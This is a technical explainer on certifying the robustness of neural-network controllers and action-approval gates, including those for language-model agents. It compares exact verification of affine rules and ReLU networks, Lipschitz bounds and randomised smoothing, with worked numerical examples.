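# Certifying neural network controllers: exact verification, Lipschitz bounds and randomised smoothing compared

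## What a robustness certificate for a learned controller states

A controller is a function that maps an observed state to an action. For example, it might take the distance and heading of a nearby aircraft and return an instruction such as "turn left". Engineers used to write such functions by hand or store them in tables, but increasingly they train a neural network instead. A neural network is a chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, and training adjusts its coefficients (the weights) until the outputs look right. A trained network can perform very well on average and still react abruptly to tiny changes in its input. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), the uncomfortable discovery of the past decade is that a great many networks change their output in response to some input changes too small to see on a screen or hear through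 a loudspeaker. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples, although the mathematics does not require an adversary.

A robustness certificate is a computed proof that no input error up to a stated size can turn one particular decision from safe to unsafe. The controller may make this decision, or a gate may. A gate is a function that scores a state together with a proposed action, then allows or refuses the action. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) studies gates for software agents built on language models. For example, a tool returns a record containing a risk score, the agent proposes to approve a transaction, and the gate decides whether the approval may go ahead. The score may be slightly out of date, so the gate, like a robot with an imprecise sensor, may be working from a slightly wrong input.

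### A reading slightly out of place

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) considers a robot that steers among pedestrians with a trained network. The network receives the position of an obstacle, but noise or an adversary has shifted the reading slightly. The network picks the quick route to the goal, through space that is empty according to the reading, and the robot hits the obstacle. Everett and colleagues assume that the true state could lie anywhere in a small ball around the observed one, so an action can be trusted only if it is acceptable throughout that ball.

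Running a network on a large number of readings drawn from the ball can miss faulty outputs between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) make this argument in *Reluplex* about ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes to turn sensor measurements into one of five advisories, and later work explored replacing the table with 45 small networks totalling under 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judge even that number insufficient for a network whose inputs vary continuously.

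Random testing can easily miss unsafe inputs. If they lie beyond a flat boundary that cuts the ball of possible readings at 99% of its radius, then with two input numbers they take up about 0.06% of the ball, and a thousand random tests will miss them more often than not. With five input numbers, which is what each ACAS Xu network receives, they take up roughly one part in 800,000. Deliberate attacks, which search for the worst input, do much better, but when one fails, a better attack might still have succeeded. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) notes that attacks overestimate a network's true robustness, while verification underestimates it.

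*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) describes simulation-based methods as more flexible than formal verification and better at scaling to nonlinear systems, but says their conclusions depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent the real ones. A certificate removes this dependence within the ball it covers.

### The vocabulary of a certificate

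Every certificate involves four objects. The first is the decision, an action a at an observed input x. The second is the safety rule, the intended specification of which actions are safe in which states. Safe(x, a) = 1 if the rule permits a at x, and 0 if it forbids it. (Reinforcement-learning papers call the controller a "policy", while security papers use that word for the safety rule.) The third is the perturbation set, which contains all the true inputs that the observed input might stand for. It is usually a ball, B(x, ε), the set of all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the largest error anyone expects. Everett and colleagues give each component of the input its own ε, since positions, angles and joint torques have different units and uncertainties. Delattre and colleagues also include discrete faults, such as a record labelled with the wrong source.

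The remaining object is the backend, the test that decides whether

Safe(x′, a) = 1 for every x′ in B(x, ε).

A backend is sound if it certifies only decisions that hold for every input in the perturbation set, and complete if it certifies all such decisions. Li, Xie and Li describe a sound backend as having no false positives and a complete one as having no false negatives. Their definitions also allow probabilistic methods, which may give a false positive with a small probability fixed in advance.

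Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone. A backend that refuses every decision is sound. Random testing that treats "no failure found" as approval is complete, because it never rejects a safe decision, but it also approves some unsafe ones. A useful comparison therefore needs two numbers, coverage and false allows. Of the decisions that are safe over the whole perturbation set, coverage is the share that the backend allows. A false allow is an allowed decision that the safety rule forbids somewhere in the perturbation set.

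The quantity that connects all of these is the margin, the distance from the observed input to the nearest input at which the decision would be unsafe:

m(x, a) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : Safe(x′, a) = 0 }.

If the backend had the margin, it could compare that value with ε and stop. For a trained gate, it usually has only the network's score, which is an estimate of the margin.

What happens after a refusal depends on the system. Delattre and colleagues send refused actions to a human reviewer, but a moving robot must do something at every step. Everett and colleagues criticise ordinary robustness analysis because it flags a decision as fragile without determining what to do next. Their method computes a guaranteed lower bound on the value of each available action over the ball, then takes the action with the highest bound. This action is the best available under a cautious estimate, but it may still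 be bad.

### A yes or no, and a radius

Certification can refer to two different problems, which Brau and colleagues separate. Verification fixes ε and checks whether the decision holds over the whole of B(x, ε). Certification, in their narrower sense, takes only the input and returns a radius within which the decision provably holds. A lower bound on the margin is enough, so the radius need not be the largest possible.

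Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary input points. For each point and each of five values of ε, they asked whether the advisory stays the same when every input component may move by up to ε. At one point, their solver found a counterexample for ε = 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, and proved that none exists for 0.025 and 0.01. Each of these results is a verification answer, and together they place the true radius at that point between 0.025 and 0.05. Further queries could locate it to any desired precision by halving the interval each time. At another point, the solver proved that the advisory stays the same even at ε = 0.1, but took 14,560 seconds, about four hours. Obtaining a certified radius by bisection therefore requires several verification runs, some of them slow.

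Verifiers can often answer "unknown" as well as "verified" or "falsified". *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states the general verification problem as showing that F(x) > 0 for all x in a region, where F can combine the controller, a model of the system it steers, and whatever condition the engineer wants to prove. The paper's tool computes a guaranteed lower bound on F. If the bound is positive, the condition is proved. Otherwise the tool splits the region into smaller pieces and bounds F again on each, and it reports one of the three answers when it finishes or runs out of time. A gate that relies on such a tool is sound only if it treats "unknown" as a refusal.

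Brau and colleagues stress that being robust is also different from having a certificate. Training on many distorted inputs may produce a robust network without providing any way to prove its robustness. Conversely, a linear classifier has an exact formula for the distance from an input to its decision boundary, but if its margins are small, the formula gives only tiny radii.

### Stable is not the same as correct

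The certificates that Brau and colleagues define compare a network's decision at x with its decisions nearby, not with an external standard of correctness. If the network is wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it makes the same wrong decision throughout the ball. The usual performance measure, certified robust accuracy, is the share of labelled test inputs on which the network is both correct and certified at ε. It accounts for correctness only on average, and inputs in use have no labels against which to check individual decisions.

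Even when the classifier is correct at x, a valid certificate can guarantee wrong outputs near x, because the correct answer may change within the certified ball. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. This means that for 87% of the test images, the classifier gives the right digit and provably keeps giving it when every pixel changes by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Tramèr and colleagues then altered images within this limit so that people would read a different digit. The classifier agreed with human readers on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and on 12% of those altered by hand, which is no better than chance.

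Correct digit recognition is hard to specify because nobody can write down what makes a 3 a 3. Albarghouthi (2021) concludes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that a full proof of correctness is unrealistic for such tasks, but that one can prove particular properties of the form "for any input such that …, the output satisfies …". Controllers are often suited to this approach. One simple rule is "If there is an obstacle to the right, do not move right". Similarly, one ACAS Xu property requires the score for doing nothing to stay below a fixed threshold whenever the intruder is distant and much slower. These properties refer to the world outside the network, so proving them establishes something about safety and not only about stability. Albarghouthi warns that finding the right properties may be harder than proving them, and that even an expert in collision avoidance might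 not cover every corner case.

A gate's certificate covers the safety rule if the backend evaluates Safe itself over B(x, ε). If the backend instead evaluates a network trained to imitate the rule, the certificate covers that network and applies to the rule only as far as the two agree. Delattre and colleagues measure this agreement, the gate's fidelity, separately from what the certificate proves.

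### What every sound backend must refuse

Delattre and colleagues prove that every sound backend must refuse to certify decisions whose margin is below ε, however it computes its answer.

1. Suppose m(x, a) < ε. The margin is the infimum of the distances from x to unsafe inputs, so at least one unsafe input x′ lies at a distance smaller than ε.
2. This x′ belongs to B(x, ε), and Safe(x′, a) = 0.
3. A sound backend allows a at x only if Safe equals 1 on all of B(x, ε). It therefore refuses.

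The argument does not depend on networks, a particular kind of norm or computing time, so neither a better algorithm nor a larger computer can get below this soundness floor. The only ways to allow more are to shrink ε, with a better sensor or fresher data, or to give up soundness. When a backend certifies a trained gate instead of the rule, the same three lines apply with the gate's boundary in place of the rule's.

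When m = ε, the backend must refuse if the unsafe set includes its own boundary, because the nearest unsafe input then lies exactly on the edge of the ball. If the unsafe set excludes its boundary, the backend may allow. This hardly matters in practice because such ties are rare. Delattre and colleagues found seven in 885,809 evaluations on one real dataset and one in 87,556 on another.

Because of the floor, a sound backend can allow at most the share of decisions whose margin is at least ε. A gate that approves only a third of its traffic may therefore be doing as well as possible, if the other two thirds have margins below ε. Coverage excludes those decisions, because it counts only decisions that are safe over the whole perturbation set.

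### Four points and one rule

A small example makes the floor concrete and allows a like-for-like comparison of methods. The state consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, and the rule for some action is

safe if 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2 is at most 1.

The input error is at most ε = 0.10, measured as straight-line distance. Since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, the distance from a safe point to the boundary is 1 minus the weighted sum. Four observed inputs cover the range of interest.

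| Point | (x1, x2) | 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2 | Margin | Safe over the whole ball? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.40 | yes |
| B | (0.45, 0.6) | 0.75 | 0.25 | yes |
| C | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.85 | 0.15 | yes |
| D | (0.65, 0.7) | 0.95 | 0.05 | no |

All four points satisfy the rule as observed, so a gate that checks only the reading allows all four. Allowing D is a mistake because its true input could be (0.71, 0.78), exactly 0.10 away, where the weighted sum is 1.05. Every sound backend rejects D, and an ideal backend rejects only D.

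Real backends usually require a larger margin than the floor, ε. The extra margin is called slack, and a backend with slack s allows a decision only when the margin exceeds ε + s. On the four points, the slack directly determines coverage.

| Slack | Points allowed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | A, B, C | 3 of 3 |
| 0.05 to just under 0.15 | A, B | 2 of 3 |
| 0.15 to just under 0.30 | A | 1 of 3 |
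| 0.30 or more | none | 0 of 3 |

Slack is a better measure than coverage alone, because coverage also depends on where the inputs lie. A backend with a slack of 0.04 and one with no slack have the same coverage here, but they would give different results on a point with margin 0.12. For many backends the slack varies from input to input. For a trained gate it can even be negative when the network overestimates the margin, and the gate can then allow points below the floor. Such an error is a false allow, even if the gate is certified in its own terms.

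### Three routes to a certificate

The main methods differ in how much of the controller or gate the person certifying it must be able to see.

Exact methods require the most information about what they certify. If the safety rule is available in readable form, as a set of affine constraints (weighted sums compared with thresholds, like the rule above), a backend can test the rule itself over the whole ball. This test does not involve a network, and Delattre and colleagues show that the slack is zero. If only a trained network is available, an exact backend needs all its weights and in practice a suitable architecture, usually one built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The answer is then sound and complete for the network, but it can take a long time to compute. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem for ReLU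 networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known algorithm can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Lipschitz methods also use the weights, but only to derive one number, a proven upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. That constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change. If a gate's score at x is larger than the bound times ε, the score stays positive throughout the ball, so the gate approves every input in it. The test takes one evaluation of the network. The bounds for ordinary networks tend to be very pessimistic, so the developer normally has to control training too, building the network from layers with known constants and training it to produce large scores. The certificate applies to the trained gate, but it can understate the gate's robustness by an amount that depends on how loose the bound is and how far the score underestimates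 the margin.

Randomised smoothing needs only the gate's outputs, so the gate can have any architecture and its supplier can keep the weights secret. The backend adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the gate on each noisy copy and takes a vote. If there is a clear majority, no change to the input within a certain radius can flip the vote, and a larger majority gives a larger radius. The certificate applies to the smoothed gate, which is the function defined by the noise and the vote, and not to the trained gate itself. Because the backend estimates the vote from a finite sample, the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%, and a higher confidence requires more evaluations.

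## Exact tests for safety rules made of affine constraints

When a backend certifies a readable safety rule directly, the proof does not involve the controller, so the controller can be a network of any size. The backend holds the proposed action a fixed and checks whether the rule permits it in every state consistent with the reading. The result does not depend on whether the controller would have proposed a in those other states.

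Organisations already write many of their rules in a suitable form. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) studies tables in Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard for recording business decisions. Each row sets a condition on every input column, such as an income range and a loan range, and gives the output when all the conditions hold. The paper treats each row as a box in the space of inputs, with sides parallel to the axes. It is easy to check whether a whole ball of possible inputs fits inside a box, and only slightly harder for other regions with flat sides.

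### The affine fragment

Delattre and colleagues call the class of rules that their exact test accepts the affine fragment. Their definition splits the state into a discrete part s, which holds labels such as the source of a record, and a continuous part x, which holds k numbers. A rule is in the fragment if, for each action a and each discrete state s, there are finitely many weight vectors w1, …, wm and thresholds b1, …, bm such that

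Safe((s, x), a) = 1 exactly when wj·x ≤ bj for every j from 1 to m.

Here w·x is the weighted sum of the k numbers. The weights and thresholds can differ between actions and between labels, so a speed limit that is lower indoors than outdoors fits the definition. Conditions with "at least" fit too, after a change of sign. For example, a vehicle that must stay two seconds behind the one ahead needs a gap g of at least 2v at speed v, which is the constraint 2v − g ≤ 0.

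A program parses the rule's source code, checks that it contains only branches on a finite list of labels and comparisons of weighted sums, and copies out the weights and thresholds. These numbers aren't estimated from examples, so there is no training error and no learned gate whose fidelity needs measuring.

### The worst point of the ball

Take a single constraint w·x ≤ b and an observed input x. The true input is x + δ, where δ is an unknown error of length at most ε.

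1. The weighted sum at the true input is w·x + w·δ.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is at most ‖w‖ times the length of δ, and therefore at most ε‖w‖.
3. The error δ = εw/‖w‖, which points straight at the boundary, has length ε and gives w·δ = ε‖w‖.

The largest value of the weighted sum over the ball is therefore exactly w·x + ε‖w‖, and the constraint holds over the whole ball if and only if

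w·x + ε‖w‖ ≤ b.

If w = 0, the constraint does not depend on x and the formula still holds. Step 2 makes the test sufficient, because no error within the ball can break the constraint when the inequality holds. Step 3 makes it necessary, because when the inequality fails, x + εw/‖w‖ is a possible true input that breaks the constraint. A rule with several constraints holds over the ball exactly when each constraint does, so the backend tests them one by one. If the source code has a strict inequality, "less than b", the test must be strict too.

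For the example rule, w = (0.6, 0.8), ‖w‖ = 1 and b = 1, so the test adds 0.10 to each weighted sum.

| Point | w·x | Largest value over the ball | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | allow |
| B | 0.75 | 0.85 | allow |
| C | 0.85 | 0.95 | allow |
| D | 0.95 | 1.05 | refuse |

Coverage is 3 of 3, and the only refusal is the one the soundness floor requires. A reviewer can check the reason for that refusal by hand, because step 3 yields the unsafe input already found for D, (0.71, 0.78).

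Rearranging the inequality gives the margin. For an input that satisfies the rule, the distance to the boundary of constraint j is (bj − wj·x)/‖wj‖, and the margin m(x, a) is the smallest of these distances. The test has zero slack because it compares the true margin with ε. The same arithmetic gives both a verdict at a fixed ε and the largest radius at which the decision holds, which the previous section treated as separate questions. If a better sensor halved the error to 0.05, the backend could allow D, whose margin is exactly 0.05.

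The mathematics is much older than its use for gates. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) derives the same extra term for robust optimisation, which studies designs that must satisfy their constraints for every value of some uncertain data. There the design is known and the coefficients are uncertain, but the algebra is the same because w·x is symmetric in w and x. Skaf (2005) uses the inequality with the radius as an unknown, in a short program that finds the largest ball inside a flat-sided region.

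Each constraint takes about k multiplications to check, because a program can compute ‖w‖ once in advance. A rule with 12 constraints on k = 8 numbers therefore takes about 96 multiplications per discrete state. For a single threshold, Delattre and colleagues measured less than a microsecond per decision.

To test their implementation of the formula, Delattre and colleagues generated 200 rules with up to 12 constraints and 8 numerical fields, and ran each on 1,000 records. They compared their program's decisions with those of Open Policy Agent, an independent rule engine, which evaluated the rules at the worst points. The two never disagreed in 200,000 cases. Because the formula selects the worst points, this agreement is mainly evidence that the code is correct. The mathematical claim rests on the three-step proof. They also checked soundness with random samples from the balls.

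### Boxes and other shapes

A Euclidean ball permits a large error in one field only if the errors in the others are small. When each sensor has its own tolerance, a box describes the uncertainty better: field i may be wrong by up to εi, whatever happens to the rest. The worst point is then a corner of the box, which one finds by moving each field by its full tolerance in the direction that raises the weighted sum. The exact test becomes

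w·x + ε1|w1| + … + εk|wk| ≤ b.

With a tolerance of 0.10 on both fields, the test adds 0.14 for the example rule instead of 0.10. The largest values are 0.74 for A, 0.89 for B, 0.99 for C and 1.09 for D. The decisions are the same, but C now passes by only 0.01 because the corners of the box are further from x than any point in the ball.

If all tolerances equal ε, the added term is ε times the 1-norm of w, the sum of the absolute weights. In general, the term is ε‖w‖\*, where the dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of length 1 in the norm that defines the perturbation set. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022), a work on structural engineering, lists the common pairs: a box with the 1-norm, a Euclidean ball with the Euclidean norm, and a set that limits the sum of the absolute errors with the largest absolute weight.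 *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) reports a theorem by Bertsimas and colleagues that covers every norm. The test therefore stays exact when the shape of the perturbation set changes, and only this term is different.

### Listing the discrete states

Labels can also be wrong, and a wrong label is a discrete change, not a small perturbation. In Delattre and colleagues' transaction example, the rule allows a higher risk score for records from a credit check than for those from a sanctions screen. If the source label is out of date, the backend may compare a correct score with the wrong threshold.

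The remedy is to run the test for every discrete state that could be the true one. Delattre and colleagues allow up to d label faults and list every state s′ within d faults of the observed state s, including s itself. For each s′, the backend looks up that state's weights and thresholds and runs the test on the ball around x. It allows the action only if every listed state passes.

The full perturbation set consists of one ball for each listed state, so a rule holds on the whole set exactly when it holds on every ball. The combined test is therefore still necessary and sufficient, and it requires the earlier test's computation multiplied by the number of listed states.

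### Separate certificates do not combine

Delattre and colleagues prove that an action can pass separate tests for wrong labels and for errors in the numbers, yet still be unsafe when both occur together. In the separate tests, one backend could keep the label fixed and certify the action against every error in the numbers, while another kept the numbers fixed and certified it against every wrong label.

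A rule with one number x and two labels, s and s′, is enough for the proof. The action is safe under s if x ≤ q and under s′ if x ≤ q − Δ, where Δ > 0. The observed label is s.

- The numerical certificate is valid if x + ε ≤ q, that is, x ≤ q − ε.
- The label certificate is valid if x ≤ q − Δ, which is the stricter of the two thresholds.
- The joint error is unsafe if x + ε > q − Δ, that is, x > q − Δ − ε.

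All three conditions hold when x is greater than q − Δ − ε and at most the smaller of q − ε and q − Δ. If Δ is smaller than ε, this interval ends at q − ε and has length Δ. Otherwise it ends at q − Δ and has length ε. The interval is therefore never empty, which proves the theorem.

The length arises because both errors use up the same distance between x and q. The separate certificates require this distance to cover only the larger of Δ and ε, but when both errors occur, it must cover their sum. The two requirements differ by the smaller of Δ and ε.

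Delattre and colleagues use q = 0.60, Δ = 0.08 and ε = 0.10, with an observed score of 0.46 from a credit check. The interval runs from just above 0.42 to 0.50 and includes this score.

| Possible truth | Highest score | Threshold | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit check, score exact | 0.46 | 0.60 | yes |
| Credit check, score off by up to 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.60 | yes |
| Sanctions screen, score exact | 0.46 | 0.52 | yes |
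| Sanctions screen, score off by up to 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.52 | no |

The separate certificates cover the first three rows. Only the joint test reaches the fourth, and it refuses the action.

The share of real inputs that fall into the gap depends on how many lie near the threshold. Delattre and colleagues wrote rules of this kind for two real datasets, kept ε at 0.10 and varied Δ. Among card payments, the share of inputs in the gap rose from 1.1% at Δ = 0.02 to 3.3% at 0.08 and 4.0% at 0.15, then stayed at 4.0% when Δ doubled to 0.30. Among processor-load readings from cloud servers, it rose from 0.2% to 19.1% and levelled off over the same range of Δ. This plateau is expected because the width of the interval depends on min(Δ, ε), which stops growing once Δ exceeds 0.10.

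Rules written by other people can have the same structure. OpenFisca, a project that turns legislation into code, includes French income ceilings for a social-housing scheme that differ between geographical zones by €5,029 to €34,543. Of 20,000 generated cases, 1,773 fell into the gap between ceilings. A gate that checked only the observed record granted all of them, and the exact joint test granted none. However, the zone is a fact about the case, not a label that software assigns to a record and might confuse. Delattre and colleagues also examined 31 candidate tools from public registries and found no documented threshold that depended on such a label. The theorem rules out separate certificates as a general method, but nobody has measured how often the failure would occur in deployed systems.

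### When the list grows too long

Suppose a state has ten label fields with five possible values each. The list has 41 states if at most one label can be wrong, 761 if at most two can, 8,441 if at most three can, and nearly 9.8 million if any number can. At 96 multiplications per state, as in the earlier example, the affine test needs about 810,000 multiplications for 8,441 states, which an ordinary processor can do in roughly a millisecond. The practical limit on the number of faults is lower when each state requires running a network. Delattre and colleagues put it at about two in their own settings, where the lists had 24 and 109 states.

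Free text has too many possible values to list, so it needs other methods. One is the form of randomised smoothing in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), which covers numerical and discrete changes together.

Adding states to the list can turn approvals into refusals but never the reverse, so a list short enough to compute can still cause too many refusals. One backend had only 17.2% coverage with three states, and adding eight that no actual fault would produce reduced it to 0.2%. Leaving states out is worse because it can make certified approvals unsafe. When Delattre and colleagues certified against one label fault and then introduced two, worst-case errors made 12.6% of the certified approvals unsafe in a finance setting and 29.7% in a server-monitoring setting. These results don't contradict the certificate, which covered only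 one fault.

### Rules outside the fragment

Many safety rules are not conjunctions of affine constraints. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a rule that keeps a vehicle's gap above its braking distance has a curved boundary. A limit on price times quantity also has a curved boundary. A robot that must stay at least a metre from a post has a safe region with a hole in it, which no conjunction of affine constraints can describe.

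The word "or" complicates exact testing even when every comparison is affine. Calvanese and colleagues give the example of a condition that holds for ages up to 18 and from 70. The difficulty arises with alternatives between numerical ranges, since the list of discrete states already separates alternatives that depend only on labels. Suppose one row of a table approves incomes from 0 to 1,000 and the next approves incomes from 1,000 to 2,000. An observed income of 980 with a tolerance of 50 is safe throughout, yet neither row contains the whole range from 930 to 1,030. Testing the rows one at a time is therefore sound here but not complete. An exact method would have to compute the forbidden region and measure the distance to it.

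An engineer can sometimes rewrite a non-affine rule as an affine one. A cap of 0.4 on the ratio of debt to income involves a division, but if income is positive throughout the perturbation set, the cap is equivalent to debt − 0.4·income ≤ 0. Rescaling can instead make an affine rule non-affine. Delattre and colleagues take logarithms of monetary amounts before they measure errors. A threshold on one amount is still a threshold after this step, but a limit on the sum of two amounts becomes curved.

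A backend that doesn't support a rule with a curved boundary could replace the curve with a straight line and carry on. Its proofs would then be valid for the straight boundary, but it could approve points that are unsafe under the true rule. Suppose the true rule was x1² + x2² ≤ 1, a disc of radius 1, and the backend replaced it with the example rule, 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2 ≤ 1, whose boundary is the tangent at (0.6, 0.8). The point (1.0, 0.2) has a weighted sum of 0.76 and passes easily, although it lies outside the disc and is already unsafe as observed. Point C lies inside the disc but only 0.099 from the edge, so an error of 0.10 can carry it outside, yet the tangent test still approves it.

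An approximation that stays inside the safe region would avoid false allows, but it would refuse some safe decisions, and someone would have to prove that it stays inside. Delattre and colleagues therefore require the program to report such a rule as unsupported and pass it to a different backend. In their tests, it rejected all 20 unsupported rules.

In the remaining case, nobody has written the rule down. The card-payment data, for example, record which transactions were fraudulent, but no formula defines fraud. A developer can only train a gate on the recorded outcomes and certify that gate. If the gate is a ReLU network, it is made of affine pieces, but usually far too many to list and test in this way.

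## Exact verification of trained ReLU networks

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. It is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. As long as no unit switches state, the network's layers combine into a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The inputs that share one pattern of active units form a region with flat sides, and the network is affine on that region. An exact backend could visit the regions one at a time and find the lowest score on each. Finding that score is a linear program, the minimisation of a weighted sum under affine constraints, which computers solve quickly.

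Exact verification is difficult because a network can have so many regions. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, which allow 2^300 activation patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Most of these never occur. For example, a single layer of 50 units has about 10^15 patterns, but with five inputs the units' boundaries can cut the input space into at most 2.4 million regions. But each further layer can cut every region again, so the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

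### A gate with two hidden units

A very small gate shows the structure. It has two inputs, two hidden units and a score:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), score = 2.8 − h1 − h2.

The gate allows the action when the score is positive. Suppose the reading is (0, 0) and each input may be wrong by up to 1, so the perturbation set is the box where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0 divide this box into four triangles.

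| Active units | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Score on the region | Lowest score in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | at most 0 | at most 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| h1 only | above 0 | at most 0 | 2.8 − x1 − x2 | 0.8, at (1, 1) |
| h2 only | at most 0 | above 0 | 2.8 − x1 + x2 | 0.8, at (1, −1) |
| both | above 0 | above 0 | 2.8 − 2·x1 | 0.8, wherever x1 = 1 |

The lowest score over the whole box is 0.8, so an exact backend allows the action. For a box that extends r in each direction, the lowest score is 2.8 − 2r. The gate therefore allows the action until r reaches 1.4, which is its exact margin at this reading, measured by the largest error in any one input.

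### One ReLU as a mixed-integer constraint

Instead of listing the regions, an engineer can describe them all at once to a mixed-integer solver, a program that optimises over ordinary numbers and yes-or-no variables together. Suppose a preliminary calculation has shown that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The output y of the unit then satisfies four constraints, in which a is a binary variable, 1 for active and 0 for inactive:

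- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z forces y = z. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y = 0. In either case, l and u are large enough that the remaining constraint has no effect. Engineers call this a big-M encoding, where M stands for such a large constant. A unit whose z cannot change sign over the box needs no binary variable.

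For the small gate, l = −2 and u = 2 for both units. The solver minimises 2.8 − y1 − y2 over the box with two binary variables, and the four settings of those variables are the four regions of the table. The advantage over a plain list is that the solver can discard many settings together. To do so, it first lets a take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a from the constraints then leaves one upper limit on y,

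y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l),

which is the straight line through the two ends of the ReLU's graph. With y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, this line encloses a triangle that contains every true pair (z, y) and some false ones. The minimum over the triangles is a valid lower bound on the score, and a positive bound settles every case it covers.

The constants affect how fast the solver runs. If the engineer used −10 and 10 instead of −2 and 2, the exact answer would still be 0.8, but the first lower bound would drop from −0.2 to −8.2, leaving the solver a much wider range of values to rule out. Tight limits on each z are therefore worth computing first.

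### Relax, bound, split, repeat

The verifier α,β-CROWN uses the same straight lines without solving a linear program for each bound. Li and colleagues describe the procedure, which for a ReLU network goes as follows.

1. Relax. Replace each unit that can change state by two lines, one above its graph and one below. The upper line is the one just derived. The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1, and the program adjusts α to get the best bound.
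2. Bound. Start from the score and work backwards. Wherever a unit enters with a positive weight, substitute its lower line, and wherever it enters with a negative weight, its upper line. Repeat for each earlier layer until only the inputs remain. The result is an affine function that never exceeds the score, and its minimum over a box is at a corner, as in the box test for affine rules.
3. Split. If the minimum is not positive, cut the box in two.
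4. Repeat on each half until every piece has a positive bound, a violating input turns up or the time runs out.

In the small gate both units have negative weights, so only the upper lines matter. Each z ranges from −2 to 2, and the upper line is z/2 + 1. Substituting it for both units gives

score ≥ 2.8 − (x1 + x2)/2 − 1 − (x1 − x2)/2 − 1 = 0.8 − x1.

The minimum over the box is −0.2. The true minimum is 0.8, so this first pass fails to certify a decision that does hold.

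To choose a cut, Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply the absolute value of each input's weight in the bound by the width of the box in that direction, then split the input with the largest product. Here the weights are −1 and 0, so the program splits x1 at zero.

- In the right half, x1 runs from 0 to 1 and each z from −1 to 2. The upper line is now (2/3)(z + 1), the two lines add up to (4/3)(x1 + 1), and the score is at least 2.8 − 8/3, or about 0.13.
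- In the left half, each z runs from −2 to 1. The upper line is (z + 2)/3, the two lines add up to (2/3)(x1 + 2), and the score is at least 2.8 − 4/3, or about 1.47.

Both bounds are positive, so one split completes the proof. It works because the upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is 1 on the original box and only 2/3 in the right half. The worst bound rises by exactly that difference. (Splitting x2 would have produced the same worst bound, so the rule gained nothing here. Li and colleagues say that it doesn't always help.)

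The program can also split on a unit instead of an input, treating "h1 active" and "h1 inactive" as separate cases. For the small gate, this split proves the inactive case immediately, with a bound of 0.8. The active case's bound stays at −0.2 until a second split, on h2, raises it to 0.8. With thousands of inputs, halving a box one direction at a time makes little progress, so verifiers tend to split on units. The developers of PyRAT, another verifier, say it splits on inputs for small problems and on units for larger ReLU networks.

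The tool is fast because of its bounding step. Li and colleagues compare the computation this step needs to that of one backward pass in training, and a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. The tool runs the quick steps first. It searches for a violating input with a gradient-based attack, then tries a single bounding pass, and starts splitting only if both are inconclusive.

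### Refusals from the relaxation and refusals from the clock

Albarghouthi distinguishes complete verification from approximate verification. Both are sound, and both can refuse a safe decision, but for different reasons.

An approximate, or incomplete, backend stops after the bounding pass. Its triangles contain pairs (z, y) that no input can produce, so its lower bound may come from a combination of hidden values that never occurs. At the corner (1, 1) of the small gate, for example, the true values are h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, but the relaxation permits h2 = 1. Running the same calculation for longer would not change this.

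| Backend | Bound on the score at r = 1 | Largest r it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, each unit bounded on its own | −1.2 | 0.70 |
| One pass with linear relaxations | −0.2 | 0.93 |
| The same after one split | 0.13 | 1.05 |
| All four regions | 0.8 | 1.40 |

The interval method allows h1 and h2 to reach 2 at the same time, although no input makes both large. The linear method tracks how each depends on x1 and x2, so the x2 terms cancel. Its slack at this reading is still 1.40 − 0.93 = 0.47.

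Given enough time to keep splitting, a complete backend would certify every r below 1.40. If it runs out of time with some pieces unproven, it returns "unknown", which a sound gate treats as a refusal. Completeness is therefore guaranteed only without a time limit. Under a deadline, coverage also depends on the processor and on luck with the order of the splits. Running on a slower machine can lead to more refusals but not to false approvals.

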